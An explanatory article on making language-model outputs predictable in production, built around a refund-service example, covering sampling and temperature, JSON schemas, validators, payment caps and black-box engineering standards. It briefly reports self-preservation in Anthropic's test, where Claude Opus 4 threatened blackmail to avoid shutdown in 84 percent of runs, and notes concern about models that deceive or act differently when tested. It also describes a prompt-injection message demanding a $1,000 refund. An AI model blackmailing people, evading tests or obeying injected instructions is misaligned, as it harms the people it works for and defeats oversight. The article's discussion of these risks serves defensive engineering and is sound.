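# Controlling and predicting the behaviour of language models in production systems

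## How does a language model produce an output, and where can an engineer intervene?

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, that takes in a piece of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Developers set the parameters by training the network to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Language models are best known as chat assistants, but many companies also build them into business software, where the output triggers a payment, a database entry or an email. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *JSONSchemaBench* that another program often reads the output in such applications. That program needs a fixed format, which plain text generation does not guarantee. Engineers therefore want to know beforehand what the model will return, and they can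 influence it at several places in the software.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are units of text such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, with the prefix "re", the word "democracy" and a question mark as examples.

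Given the tokens so far, the network computes one number for every entry in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so a formula called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

```
p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + ... + exp(z_V))
```

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

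Suppose the logits for the next token are 4.0 for "refund", 2.5 for "deny" and 1.0 for "escalate", and the rest of the vocabulary scores low enough to ignore. The exponentials of the three logits are 54.6, 12.2 and 2.7, which add up to 69.5. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039.

A separate piece of software, the sampler, then picks the token. *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes the usual rules. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scored token, here "refund". Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, so the same scores give "deny" or "escalate" in a little more than one draw in five. Top-k sampling draws only from the k highest-scored tokens, so with k set to 2, "escalate" could never be drawn. Random draws help avoid the unnatural text that greedy decoding can produce. Engineers can also adjust the temperature,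 a number that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw.

The sampler then appends the chosen token to the text, and the network computes new logits for the longer text. This loop repeats until the sampler picks a special end-of-sequence token or the output reaches a length limit. The repeated process of turning logits into chosen tokens is called decoding.

The basic loop never goes back to revise a token. If the loop samples "deny", every later token depends on text that contains "deny", and the model will probably give a fluent reason for denying. Krishnamurthy says early errors propagate this way because the network has no strong tendency to steer the text back towards the facts. A longer output is also more likely to depart from the top-scored token at some step. If each step has a 1 percent chance of departing, an output of 40 tokens has about a one-in-three chance of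 doing so at least once.

### A refund service

Consider an online shop that wants to automate its refunds. A customer writes that the kettle from order 5518 arrived last week with a cracked lid, and that she would like her money back. The kettle cost 40 dollars, and the shop refunds damaged goods that customers report within 30 days. The shop's software sends the message, the order details and the refund rules to a language model, and it needs back a small record that a payment program can act on:

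```json
{
  "action": "refund",
  "amount": 40,
  "reason": "Item arrived damaged; reported within 30 days."
}
```

The notation is JSON, a text format for exchanging data between programs. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) defines a JSON object as a collection of name/value pairs inside curly brackets. A value can be a string of characters, a number, true, false, null, a list or another object.

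A payment program that expects this record cannot use a reply like "Happy to help, we'll send you the forty dollars!" Subtler faults do as much damage. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation of a feature for the company's Claude models, lists broken JSON syntax, missing fields and inconsistent data types among the things that go wrong even with careful instructions. Engineers guard against them with a schema, a formal description of the fields, types and values that an output must have. Most write it in a language called JSON Schema:

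```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "action": { "enum": ["refund", "deny", "escalate"] },
    "amount": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 500 },
    "reason": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["action", "amount", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The "enum" line allows only three actions. The amount must be a number between 0 and 500, the price of the most expensive item in the shop. All three fields must be present, and the last line rules out any extra ones.

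A schema in effect divides all possible documents into those that fit it and those that do not. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft internet standard, requires that the result depend only on the schema and the document. A program that applies the schema therefore cannot look up what the kettle cost, so a refund of 400 dollars passes as easily as a refund of 40. A record that combines "deny" with an amount of 40 also passes, even though it makes no sense. A longer schema with if/then rules could exclude that combination.

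### The system around the model

The model in this service computes logits. Everything else belongs to the system: the prompt (the text the shop sends to the model), the serving software that runs the network and the sampler, the checks, the payment program and the logs. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) also counts data, memory and human oversight, and gives an example of a failure in which no part is obviously at fault. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The refund service could fail in the same way if it retrieved last year's returns policy. A company that rents access to a model normally leaves the parameters unchanged but controls most of the rest of the system.

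```
message -> PROMPT -> model -> DECODING -> record -> OUTPUT CHECK -> PERMITTED ACTIONS -> payment
           (MONITORING covers every step)
```

In the prompt, the shop can state its rules, add the order details and show a few model answers. This is easy and often works well. But instructions in a prompt only shift the probabilities, and Krishnamurthy notes that once generation starts, the prompt is just the first part of the token sequence, with no special status. The customer's message is part of the same sequence, so it can shift the probabilities too. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* illustrates this danger with a message that tells the model to ignore its instructions and refund 1,000 dollars. The guide recommends screening incoming messages before anything reaches the refund function, using length limits, blocklists and a small model that flags unsafe requests.

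Besides changing how the sampler picks tokens, engineers can control the output more firmly by blocking every token that would break the schema, a technique called structured decoding. Once the text has reached the value of "action", only tokens that lead to one of the three permitted words remain available. Structured decoding may not enforce every part of the schema, however. Most of the helper programs that Anthropic supplies remove numerical limits such as "minimum" and "maximum" from the schema before sending it, and put them into the field's description as plain text. The 500-dollar limit on the amount field therefore depends on a later check, in which helpers that validate responses test the finished answer against the original schema.

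An output validator performs that check. It accepts a finished output, rejects it or sends it back for another attempt. The shop can write a validator that makes checks a schema cannot, such as comparing the amount with the price of the kettle. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, organise their design around this idea, treating whatever a model produces as a proposal until an exit check accepts it. The conditions for acceptance must stay the same from run to run, even if the way the model reaches a proposal varies.

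The shop can require a person's approval before an accepted record leads to a payment. For example, it might let the payment program issue refunds of up to 100 dollars each and 2,000 dollars a day in total, and hold everything else for a member of staff. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* shows how such a pause works in code that cancels an order. The software records a request for approval instead of cancelling the order, returns a saved state, and continues from that state once someone approves or rejects the request. OpenAI advises placing checks right next to the function that has the real-world effect, because checks on the first input and the final output can miss calls in between.

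Monitoring is the last step and continues for as long as the system runs. The system logs each message, record, check result and payment, and staff grade a sample of the logs. Pan and colleagues add that test results apply only to the exact configuration the engineers tested. Engineers therefore need to retest the affected parts whenever they introduce a new prompt, model version or tool.

An agent is a system in which a model chooses a sequence of actions, such as calls to other software, to finish a task. In the refund service, ordinary code fixes the steps and the model only fills in a record, so the service is not an agent. It would become one if the model could choose when to look up the order, question the customer or issue the payment.

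### Five properties behind the word "predictable"

An engineer who asks for a predictable refund service might want any of five things.

| Property | What it means for the refund service |
|---|---|
| Repeatable | The same message gets the same record every time. |
| Well-formed | Every record satisfies the schema. |
| Correct | The record matches what the shop's rules require in that case. |
| Bounded | Whatever the model returns, the harm stays below a known limit. |
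| Forecastable | The shop can estimate in advance how often the service will fail. |

Each of these can hold while the other four fail.

A service could be perfectly repeatable and still useless, for example if it answered the kettle message with the same rambling paragraph every time, promising 4,000 dollars. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction by measuring consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. The measure equals 1 for an agent that always succeeds and also for one that always fails.

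Experiments with agents suggest that consistent wrong answers are common enough to worry about. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), 21 of 94 questions got the same answer in at least 60 percent of runs but a correct answer in at most 20 percent. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that consistency is some guide to correctness overall. Accuracy was 82 to 87 percent, depending on the model, on tasks where an agent followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41 to 65 percent on tasks where it followed four or more. But on hard tasks, 52 of the 61 consistent pairings of a task with a model were scored as wrong, and the paper classes roughly 70 percent of those 52 as genuine cases of an agent settling on a wrong answer. Repeated agreement is therefore weak evidence of correctness on hard tasks, where the shop would most like to rely on it.

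The shop may also not need strict repeatability. If the later steps use only the action and the amount, two records that match on both but word the reason differently are what Mandl and colleagues call "process-equivalent".

A service that combines structured decoding with random sampling could produce correctly formatted output with unreliable content. The kettle message might bring a refund of 40 dollars on one run, 400 on the next and a denial on the third, all in valid JSON. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, calls such failures silent because the output parses correctly and no program raises an error.

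It is unusual for a system to have correctness alone, but it is possible. A model could make the right decision every time but express it in free prose, worded differently on each run. The payment program could not use those answers, although a clerk could. If the shop also set no limits on payments and never graded the answers, it would have no protection against the model's first mistake and no reason to expect the model to keep being right.

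A bound, by contrast, holds however the model behaves. The 2,000-dollar daily cap keeps automatic refunds within that sum even if the model returns random records. But it does not help customers whom the service wrongly turns away, so a bound's usefulness depends on which harms it covers. Rabanser and colleagues leave the severity of failures out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, an average would hide the danger of a system that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 percent.

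Finally, suppose the shop grades the service's answers to 1,000 randomly chosen messages and finds 120 failures of all kinds, from broken JSON to excessive refunds. If next month's messages resemble the sample, the shop can expect about 12 percent to fail, give or take two percentage points. It can then hire staff to handle the complaints without knowing which customers will complain. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly, to mean that an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, so that tasks given 80 percent confidence succeed 80 percent of the time. That helps in choosing which records to send to a person, whereas the shop's forecast is of the whole service's failure rate. Such a forecast needs what Pan and colleagues require of any reliability claim: a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions.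 If a holiday sale brought in a different kind of complaint, the 12 percent estimate might no longer hold.

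## What does "black box" mean in engineering practice?

A black box is a system that people know by its inputs and outputs, not by its inner workings. The shop in the example treated its model as a black box when it estimated the 12 percent failure rate by grading answers, without knowing how the model arrives at them. The term began as a neutral name for an ordinary engineering problem, but when people apply it to AI, they often mean it as a complaint.

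### Where the term comes from

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956), a textbook on control and communication in machines and living things, devotes a chapter to the black box problem. In one example, a secret, sealed bomb-sight has become defective, and someone must decide without opening it whether to send it for repair or scrap it. In another, a telephone engineer has to locate a fault by running tests because he cannot dismantle a mass of working machinery. Ashby also mentions a child who learns to open a door without seeing the mechanism that links the handle to the latch.

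The method is the same in each case. The experimenter chooses which inputs to vary and which outputs to observe, then writes down the state of both at each moment. Ashby calls this record the protocol, and he points out that everything anyone can learn about the box has to come from it. In one of his exercises the box has an input with two settings, α and β, and an output with four readings, f, g, h and j. Sorting a record of 17 moments gives this table:

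| Present reading | Next reading with input α | Next reading with input β |
|---|---|---|
| f | f | h |
| g | j | never observed |
| h | j | h |
| j | f | f |

Each combination of reading and input always led to the same next reading, so the experimenter can predict the box's next reading without knowing what it contains. One cell will stay empty, however, because the box showed g at the start and no input ever brings it back, so nobody can find out what β would have done there.

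If the same combination sometimes led to different readings, the experimenter could look for a missing variable. Ashby's example is a chemist whose results become regular once she takes traces of chloride into account. The experimenter could instead stop trying to predict single steps and check whether averages, such as the shop's 12 percent, hold steady over long stretches of the record.

Both methods are routine today. In system identification, engineers vary the fuel supply to a furnace, record the temperature and fit an equation to the results. In black-box testing, software testers compare a program's outputs with its specification without reading the code. Neither practice implies that anything is wrong with the furnace or the program. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work, notes that people often prefer the black-box view even when they can easily look inside. For example,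 they can estimate a city's carbon dioxide emissions from the amount of fuel that enters it, and following every tank to its building would only complicate the calculation. Ashby even says that all real objects are black boxes. A cyclist sees the pedals and the chain but can ride well without seeing the forces between the atoms of the metal.

The method cannot always identify a system's mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Ashby describes a heavy wheel that turns on a spring in a trough of liquid, and an electrical circuit with an inductance, a resistance and a capacitance. If someone matches their values suitably and covers both mechanisms, the two output dials will agree for every sequence of inputs, so no number of tests will distinguish the machines.

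### Four meanings that come apart

People now use "black box" in at least four ways. They may mean that a description covers only a component's behaviour, that the supplier withholds the internals, that nobody understands the internals even though they can be inspected, or that nobody can predict what the component will do. An engineer can choose to describe any component purely by its behaviour. The other three meanings are facts about a component and the people who deal with it, and each can be true without the others.

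| Component | Can its user inspect the inside? | Does anyone understand how it works? | Can its user predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed pocket calculator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random-number program with published code and a secret starting value | All but the starting value | Yes | No |
| Lithium as a psychiatric drug | Yes | Only in part | On average, at known doses |
| Language model with published parameters | Yes | Only in part | On familiar kinds of input |
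| Language model behind an API | No | Only in part | On familiar kinds of input |

A pseudo-random generator is a program that computes random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed. Anyone who has the code and the seed can compute the whole sequence, but with a good generator, someone who has only the code cannot in practice guess the next number. Knowing the whole mechanism is therefore not enough to predict the output while one variable stays hidden. Ashby describes two observers who disagree about whether a machine behaves regularly, because one of them can see a part that is hidden from the other. Samplers for language models normally use a pseudo-random generator to choose tokens, so some of the variation in a model's answers has this ordinary cause.

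Lithium is the reverse case. Doctors have prescribed it for bipolar disorder for decades without an agreed explanation of how it steadies mood. They know from trials how often it helps. They also know the blood concentration at which it becomes toxic, so they measure patients' levels regularly.

Some developers publish their models' parameters. An engineer can read every number in one of these open-weight models and follow every multiplication. She can also run the model on a particular message to see how it responds. But she cannot tell from the numbers why the model scored "deny" above "refund", or how it would handle a kind of message that nobody has thought to try.

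Most companies use a model through an API, an interface for sending requests to software on another company's computers. The supplier then withholds the parameters as well, and often much else. In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) calls this secrecy a policy decision rather than a black box, and warns against confusing it with the research problem of explaining how the network works. Nobody can yet fully explain how the network turns its billions of numbers into particular words, but a supplier could publish its training data, its criteria for selecting that data and its hidden instructions tomorrow. Salvaggio gives the example of Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which owed its distinctive character to a line of plain English in its hidden instructions.

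For the refund service, the shop can ask for a contract that requires its supplier to disclose version changes. It can also record seeds and settings to remove some of the unexplained variation, but neither step would explain why the model decides as it does.

### How engineers admit a component they cannot see into

Suppose a boiler manufacturer buys temperature sensors without knowing their circuit. The data sheet is the specification. It states that readings will be within half a degree (the tolerance) of the true temperature between 0 and 100 °C. To see how real sensors behave, the manufacturer tests a batch in a water bath at ten temperatures, a step engineers call characterisation. It also fits a mechanical cut-out that shuts off the burner at 110 °C whatever the sensor reads, and it logs the readings so that a technician will notice if they drift. Ten temperatures are enough because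 the sensor's error changes smoothly with temperature, so a sensor that is accurate at 40 and 50 °C will almost certainly be accurate at 45 °C.

Software offers no such assurance, since a program can handle 40 and 50 correctly and fail at 45. Engineers have still found ways to use programs they did not write and cannot fully examine, even where lives depend on them. *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome, summarises a 2001 study for the UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. They write that such software is usually a black box with little design documentation, and that it often has extra functions that could endanger the system around it. They recommend first working out how each component could fail dangerously and then limiting the effect. Engineers can isolate the component, wrap it in code that restricts which of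 its functions other programs can use, check its results for credibility, or add an external interlock like the boiler's cut-out.

Their worked example is DUST-EXPERT, a program that advises factories on explosive dusts. It was allowed to give a dangerous answer in at most one consultation in 100, and its developers aimed for one in 1,000. It ran on Microsoft Windows, which they could not verify but accepted because its relevant failures would show up as a crash or a freeze, which the user would notice. Errors in the dust calculations would have been harder to see, so the developers put more work into checking the calculations, including proofs about the specification, analysis of the source code and statistical tests. A language model typically fails by producing a well-formed record with the wrong amount in it, which is closer to a calculation error than to a crash.

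Long use elsewhere also counts as evidence for an opaque component. Bishop and colleagues give a lower bound on the mean time to failure (MTTF), the average time a program runs before it fails:

```
MTTF ≥ (e × t) / (N × d)
```

Here t is the total time the program has been in use, N is the number of faults it had at release, d is the number of times it fails before its developers fix a given fault, and e is about 2.718. If a program had 20 original faults and has had 1,000 years of use across all its installations, and its developers fix each fault at its first failure, the bound is 136 years. If an upgrade then introduces five new faults and has had only ten years of use, the bound drops below 5.4 years, because the new faults have had little time to cause failures. A good record therefore applies only to one version of a program, and a supplier that keeps adding functions may never build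 one up.

The formula does not fit language models well. It assumes a fixed number of faults that developers remove one by one. A shop that finds a wrong refund cannot remove the cause from a rented model. If the supplier retrains the model, its behaviour may also change on messages it used to handle correctly.

### The medical-device standard

Medical-device makers have turned these habits into formal duties. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical device software* (2015), known as IEC 62304, sets out how to develop and maintain their software. It uses the same abbreviation, SOUP, for "software of unknown provenance". The definition, which the consultancy Johner Institute quotes in full, covers generally available software not developed for use in the device, and older software without adequate records of its development. "Unknown" therefore refers to the software's origin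 and records, not its quality.

When an infusion pump runs on a purchased operating system, the pump's manufacturer has to specify and test only the functions the pump needs, such as access to the disk and the ability to run several processes at once. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, says the standard does not require the manufacturer to specify and check the entire operating system, which would be impossible. The manufacturer also has to state what the operating system requires, such as how much memory. The institute advises recording the operating system's name, version and supplier, and where the supplier publishes bug reports, because the manufacturer must keep watching for new faults after the pump goes on sale. If the supplier issues an update, the manufacturer has to assess its effect on the pump and check the requirements again, according to the industry guide MedDeviceGuide.

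The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses similar issues in *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023). According to the trade publication MedTech Intelligence, the FDA recommends that manufacturers explain what the software does, how they know it works and how they will keep track of it. For higher-risk devices, the FDA also expects evidence about the supplier's development methods. The Johner Institute notes that manufacturers often cannot get this evidence, but may instead be able to show that other measures in the device have reduced the risk enough.

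A general-purpose language model appears to fit the definition of SOUP, since it is already on the market and was not developed for a particular device. Much of the procedure would still apply if a manufacturer used one to turn a nurse's dictated note into a medication record. The manufacturer could fix the model version, follow the supplier's notices, retest after each change and reject any dose above a set maximum.

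Writing the requirements is the difficult part. According to the standard's introduction, a manufacturer can establish that software is safe only if it knows what the software is intended to do. The standard defines an "anomaly" as a departure from what people expect based on specifications, design documents or experience. For the operating system, one sentence can state what to expect: a file must read back exactly as the program wrote it. That requirement covers every possible file, including those nobody will ever test.

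"The record must contain the dose that the nurse ordered", which sounds just as general, doesn't settle what to record if the nurse says "same as yesterday, or half if he's still drowsy". The refund rules have similar gaps. They cover the kettle, but not a customer who writes on day 31 because the parcel came late, or one who admits that she may have dropped the box. The shop turned to a language model largely because it could not write down in advance what to do with every message. Most possible inputs therefore have no specification to test against.

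The shop cannot fill the gaps by testing more, either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible messages of 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. The shop also cannot infer the model's behaviour between tested points, as is possible with the sensor. Changing "cracked" to "scratched" might reverse the decision or leave it unchanged, and no data sheet gives a tolerance for a changed word. Customers can also deliberately look for wording that produces a refund, a problem that boiler makers do not face with the sensor.

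The shop's schema, payment limits and a target error rate are also specifications, but they constrain only the format of the outputs, the amounts paid and the average quality. They don't specify the right answer to an unusual message.

Bishop and colleagues say that black-box evidence is often enough, but that for the most safety-critical uses, assessors may consider some other kinds of evidence essential, such as source code analysis. A language model has no real equivalent of source code. Engineers can read its parameters, at least if the model is open-weight, but doing so does not reveal the rules that determine its output. The precedent of SOUP therefore supports using language models where mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch, and gives much less support where mistakes are harmful and hard to catch.

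Revised standards will not close this gap soon. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that a second edition of IEC 62304 was still in draft and might not appear until 2029. According to a webinar that the software vendor Jama Software hosted with a contributor to the new edition, the decision to keep AI largely out of it was deliberate. Manufacturers do have a new companion document on risk management, ISO/TS 24971-2:2026. According to the standards organisation NSF, it relates risks specific to machine learning to the existing process and adds no new requirements.

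### Is a controlled component still a black box?

An engineer who has enclosed a model in this way might reject the label "black box". The shop knows that every record fits the schema, that no large refund goes out without a clerk's approval, and roughly how often the records are wrong. It may have no use for an account of the parameters. Ashby's book supports this view. He advises anyone who faces a very large system to give up on knowing all of it and look for partial knowledge that is complete in itself and sufficient for the purpose. For example, someone who knows only the rules for odd and even numbers knows almost nothing about multiplication, but can still tell that 14,792 times any whole number is even.

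*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasts generative models with ordinary software. A food-delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. Generative models, in a phrase Amodei borrows from his co-founder Chris Olah, are "grown more than they are built". Their developers cannot say precisely why a model chooses one word over another, or why a usually accurate model sometimes makes a mistake. Amodei argues that this makes it hard for developers to rule out harmful behaviour in advance or to set firm limits on a model's errors. For instance, they can find out whether a certain wording gets a model past its restrictions only by trying it.

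The shop's test results may not carry over to new conditions. Suppose two models each get 950 of 1,000 test messages right. One applies the 30-day rule. The other grants refunds to customers who quote an order number, because those customers usually deserved a refund in the examples in its prompt. Quoting an order number and qualifying for a refund nearly always went together in the test messages, so the two models score the same. Then the shop introduces a contact form that fills in the order number automatically, and the second model starts to refund almost everyone. The schema does not catch the mistake, since all the records are valid.

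The engineer can reasonably reply that the shop would have seen the problem if it had graded a small sample of messages from the new form before launch, and that the daily cap limits the loss to 2,000 dollars a day in any case. Knowing a mechanism also does not guarantee a usable prediction. Ashby remarks that Newton's theory solves every problem of gravitation in principle, but that the calculations become prohibitive for as few as half a dozen bodies. Astronomers who study a cluster of 20,000 stars ask simpler questions, such as whether it will contract into a ball or spread into a disc. A complete description of a language model might be just as unmanageable, and doctors prescribe lithium with a much less complete account of how it works.

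But even partial knowledge of a mechanism can help an engineer decide where to test. Ashby concedes that an experimenter who knows nothing about a box can do no better than vary its inputs at random, while one who has worked with similar boxes can explore more efficiently. If the shop had known that its model relied on order numbers, a dozen well-chosen messages would have exposed the fault before anyone thought of a new form.

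Behavioural tests may also miss some faults entirely. Amodei is concerned about models that deceive, and he compares testing for this from the outside to asking a man whether he is a terrorist. Passing a test means little if the component behaves differently when tested. Ordinary software can do this too. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them.

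Both sides are right about different properties. Neither the payment cap nor the 12 percent estimate depends on knowing the model's reasons. Under new conditions, outer controls can still limit the damage, but they don't predict how the model will behave. The shop can accept this because it knows the most it could lose in a day. The maker of the medication recorder is in a worse position, because a dose below the permitted maximum can still be wrong for the patient. Sometimes the user must also provide the reasons for a decision. Amodei mentions mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. Checking the decision alone cannot meet that requirement.

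Salvaggio objects to the mystery that surrounds the label. In his view, the general workings of language models are well known: they produce text that fits the prompt by following patterns in their training data. He discusses a test in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model received emails showing that an engineer planned to shut it down and implying that he was having an affair. It threatened to blackmail him in 84 percent of runs. Salvaggio finds this unsurprising because the scenario left only blackmail or acceptance of the shutdown. His explanation makes the result easier to understand afterwards, but nobody could have used it to predict a rate of 84 percent rather than 20, so an engineer who needed the figure would still have had to run the test. He and Amodei disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest, since Salvaggio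 accepts that developers have no precise control over the connections inside a model.

Interpretability research, which studies those connections, offers only limited help to companies that use models in 2026. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion. When researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They have also traced some chains of features, such as the one from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In one exercise, several teams identified a flaw that colleagues had deliberately planted in a model, and some of them made good use of these tools. But finding a fault that one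 already suspects is easier than showing that no others exist. Anthropic aims to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, and Amodei expected a dependable general diagnosis to take five to ten years. The tools also need access to the values inside the network. A company with an open-weight model and the right specialists can try them, but one that rents its model through an API has to rely on the supplier.

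## What does lowering the temperature change?

Lowering the temperature makes the sampler pick the top-scored token more often. Since it never changes which token scores highest, it can make a service more consistent without making it more accurate. A low temperature has long been a standard way to make output predictable. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) recommends 0 to 0.3 for automation that must be repeatable and 0.7 to 1.0 for creative writing. But OpenAI and Anthropic no longer accept such settings on many of their newer models.

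### The formula

The sampler divides every logit by the temperature, T, before it applies the softmax:

```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + ... + exp(z_V / T))
```

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Suppose the refund service receives a message that is less clear-cut than the one about the kettle, and the logits are 2 for "refund", 1 for "deny" and 0 for "escalate". The probabilities then depend on the temperature as follows:

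| Temperature | refund | deny | escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is exp(d/T), where d is the difference between their logits and T is the temperature. If the logit for "refund" is 1 higher than the logit for "deny", "refund" is 2.7 times as likely at T = 1, 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5 and 148 times as likely at T = 0.2. Halving the temperature squares the ratio, but no positive temperature changes which token is more likely.

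Lowering the temperature has a larger effect over a long output. In the 40-token output, the model has a 1 percent chance of departing from the top-scored token at each step. If that 1 percent belongs to a single other token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of at least one departure from about 33 percent to 0.4 percent.

The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so serving software uses greedy decoding instead, always choosing the most probable token. Sampling approaches the same behaviour as T shrinks. In practice, identical requests still sometimes produce different outputs.

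Two related settings remove unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling with k = 2 again rules out "escalate", and at T = 1 the sampler rescales the other two probabilities to 73.1 and 26.9 percent. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top-scored tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, "refund" and "deny" together reach 91 percent, so "escalate" is also removed. If "refund" alone had 95 percent, it would be the only token left. Either cut-off could hurt the shop, because "escalate" brings in a member of staff, which unclear messages need.

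### When the top-scored answer is wrong

Suppose that in the message a customer reports a cracked teapot 45 days after delivery. The shop's limit is 30 days, so the right action is "deny", which the model ranks second. The service chooses "deny" in about a quarter of runs at T = 1 and in fewer than one run in a hundred at T = 0.2. With greedy decoding, it wrongly pays for the teapot every time.

A low temperature can still be better on average. If 100 messages had these same three probabilities, and the top-scored action were right for 80 of them and the second for 20, the service would handle about 58 correctly at T = 1 and about 80 at T = 0.2. The gain comes entirely from messages the model already ranked correctly, and the other 20 customers almost always get the wrong answer.

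Retrying is also less useful at a low temperature. If the shop sends the teapot message three times at T = 1, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one answer is "deny". At T = 0.2 the chance is 2 percent. The shop also loses a warning sign, because a person should probably look at any message that gets different answers on different runs. At T = 0.2 the runs nearly always give the same answer, even though the model's scores are as close as before.

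### What the experiments found

This arithmetic covers a single choice between three words. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and a random draw early on can change everything that follows. Experiments on how temperature affects accuracy have had conflicting results. The older study Renze (2024) gave multiple-choice problems to models of the time and found no statistically significant difference between temperatures of 0 and 1. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) cites it as evidence against a body of work in which the decoding method does affect accuracy.

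The effect of lowering the temperature may depend on the model as well as the task. *Breakdance Video classification in the age of Generative AI* (2025) compared greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, with sampling at T = 1 across fine-tuned models of increasing complexity. Greedy decoding performed about the same with all of them. Sampling did poorly with the simplest models but was more accurate than greedy decoding with more complex ones, though the improvement eventually levelled off. These results come from one narrow task.

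The clearest evidence against very low temperatures concerns reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. A response counted as looping if the same sequence of 30 units of text appeared in it at least 20 times.

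All the models looped at low temperatures, and looping became rarer as the temperature rose. Smaller models looped more often. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76 percent of responses, compared with 37 percent for a 32-billion-parameter one. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger teacher model, looped in 30 percent of responses, while its teacher looped in only 4 percent. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51 percent of attempts at the hardest problems and 13 percent at the easiest.

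In one of these loops, the problem was to pair the letters A to L into six two-letter words. The small model counted the pairings correctly, then kept restating that each word is a sorted pair and never moved on. The teacher, continuing greedily from the same text, made progress. The loop therefore required not just greedy decoding but also a model that scored repetition above the next useful step.

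Pipis and colleagues explain how training can produce such scores. Suppose the training examples take a useful step 70 percent of the time and go back to the start 30 percent of the time. Only one of five possible useful steps is right in any situation, and the model cannot learn which, so in training it does best by splitting the 70 percent evenly, giving each step 14 percent. Going back is always the same easy step, so it keeps its full 30 percent. This makes it the top-scored option, and greedy decoding picks it every time, even though the examples usually took a useful step.

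The temperature formula gives a 30 percent chance of going back at T = 1, 48 percent at T = 0.5 and 90 percent at T = 0.2. A higher temperature gets the model out of the loop, but the model still chooses among the five steps at random. In an artificial path-finding task built on this pattern, small models trained from scratch scored below chance at T = 0 and only about as well as chance at higher temperatures. The real models showed a similar limit. At high temperatures, the small OpenThinker models rarely looped but still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. Because of these limits, the paper calls temperature a "stopgap".

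These results apply less directly to the refund service. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, the problems were far harder than a typical refund, and several models without long reasoning rarely looped. But a shop that runs a small reasoning model on its own hardware shouldn't assume that a temperature of zero is safe. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, suppliers of reasoning models usually suggest temperatures between 0.6 and 1.

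### Using variety on purpose

Random variation is useful when an engineer can combine several answers. Suppose a reasoning model has three ways to begin its analysis of a difficult message, with probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent. The first leads to "deny", and the other two lead to the correct answer, "refund". Greedy decoding always takes the first route, so it is always wrong. Sampling at T = 1 gives "refund" in 60 percent of runs.

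The shop can improve on that by sampling several answers and taking a majority vote. If the runs are independent, a vote over 5 answers is right 68 percent of the time, and a vote over 25 is right 85 percent, at 25 times the cost of a single answer. With greedy decoding, the 25 answers would all be the same, so voting would not improve accuracy.

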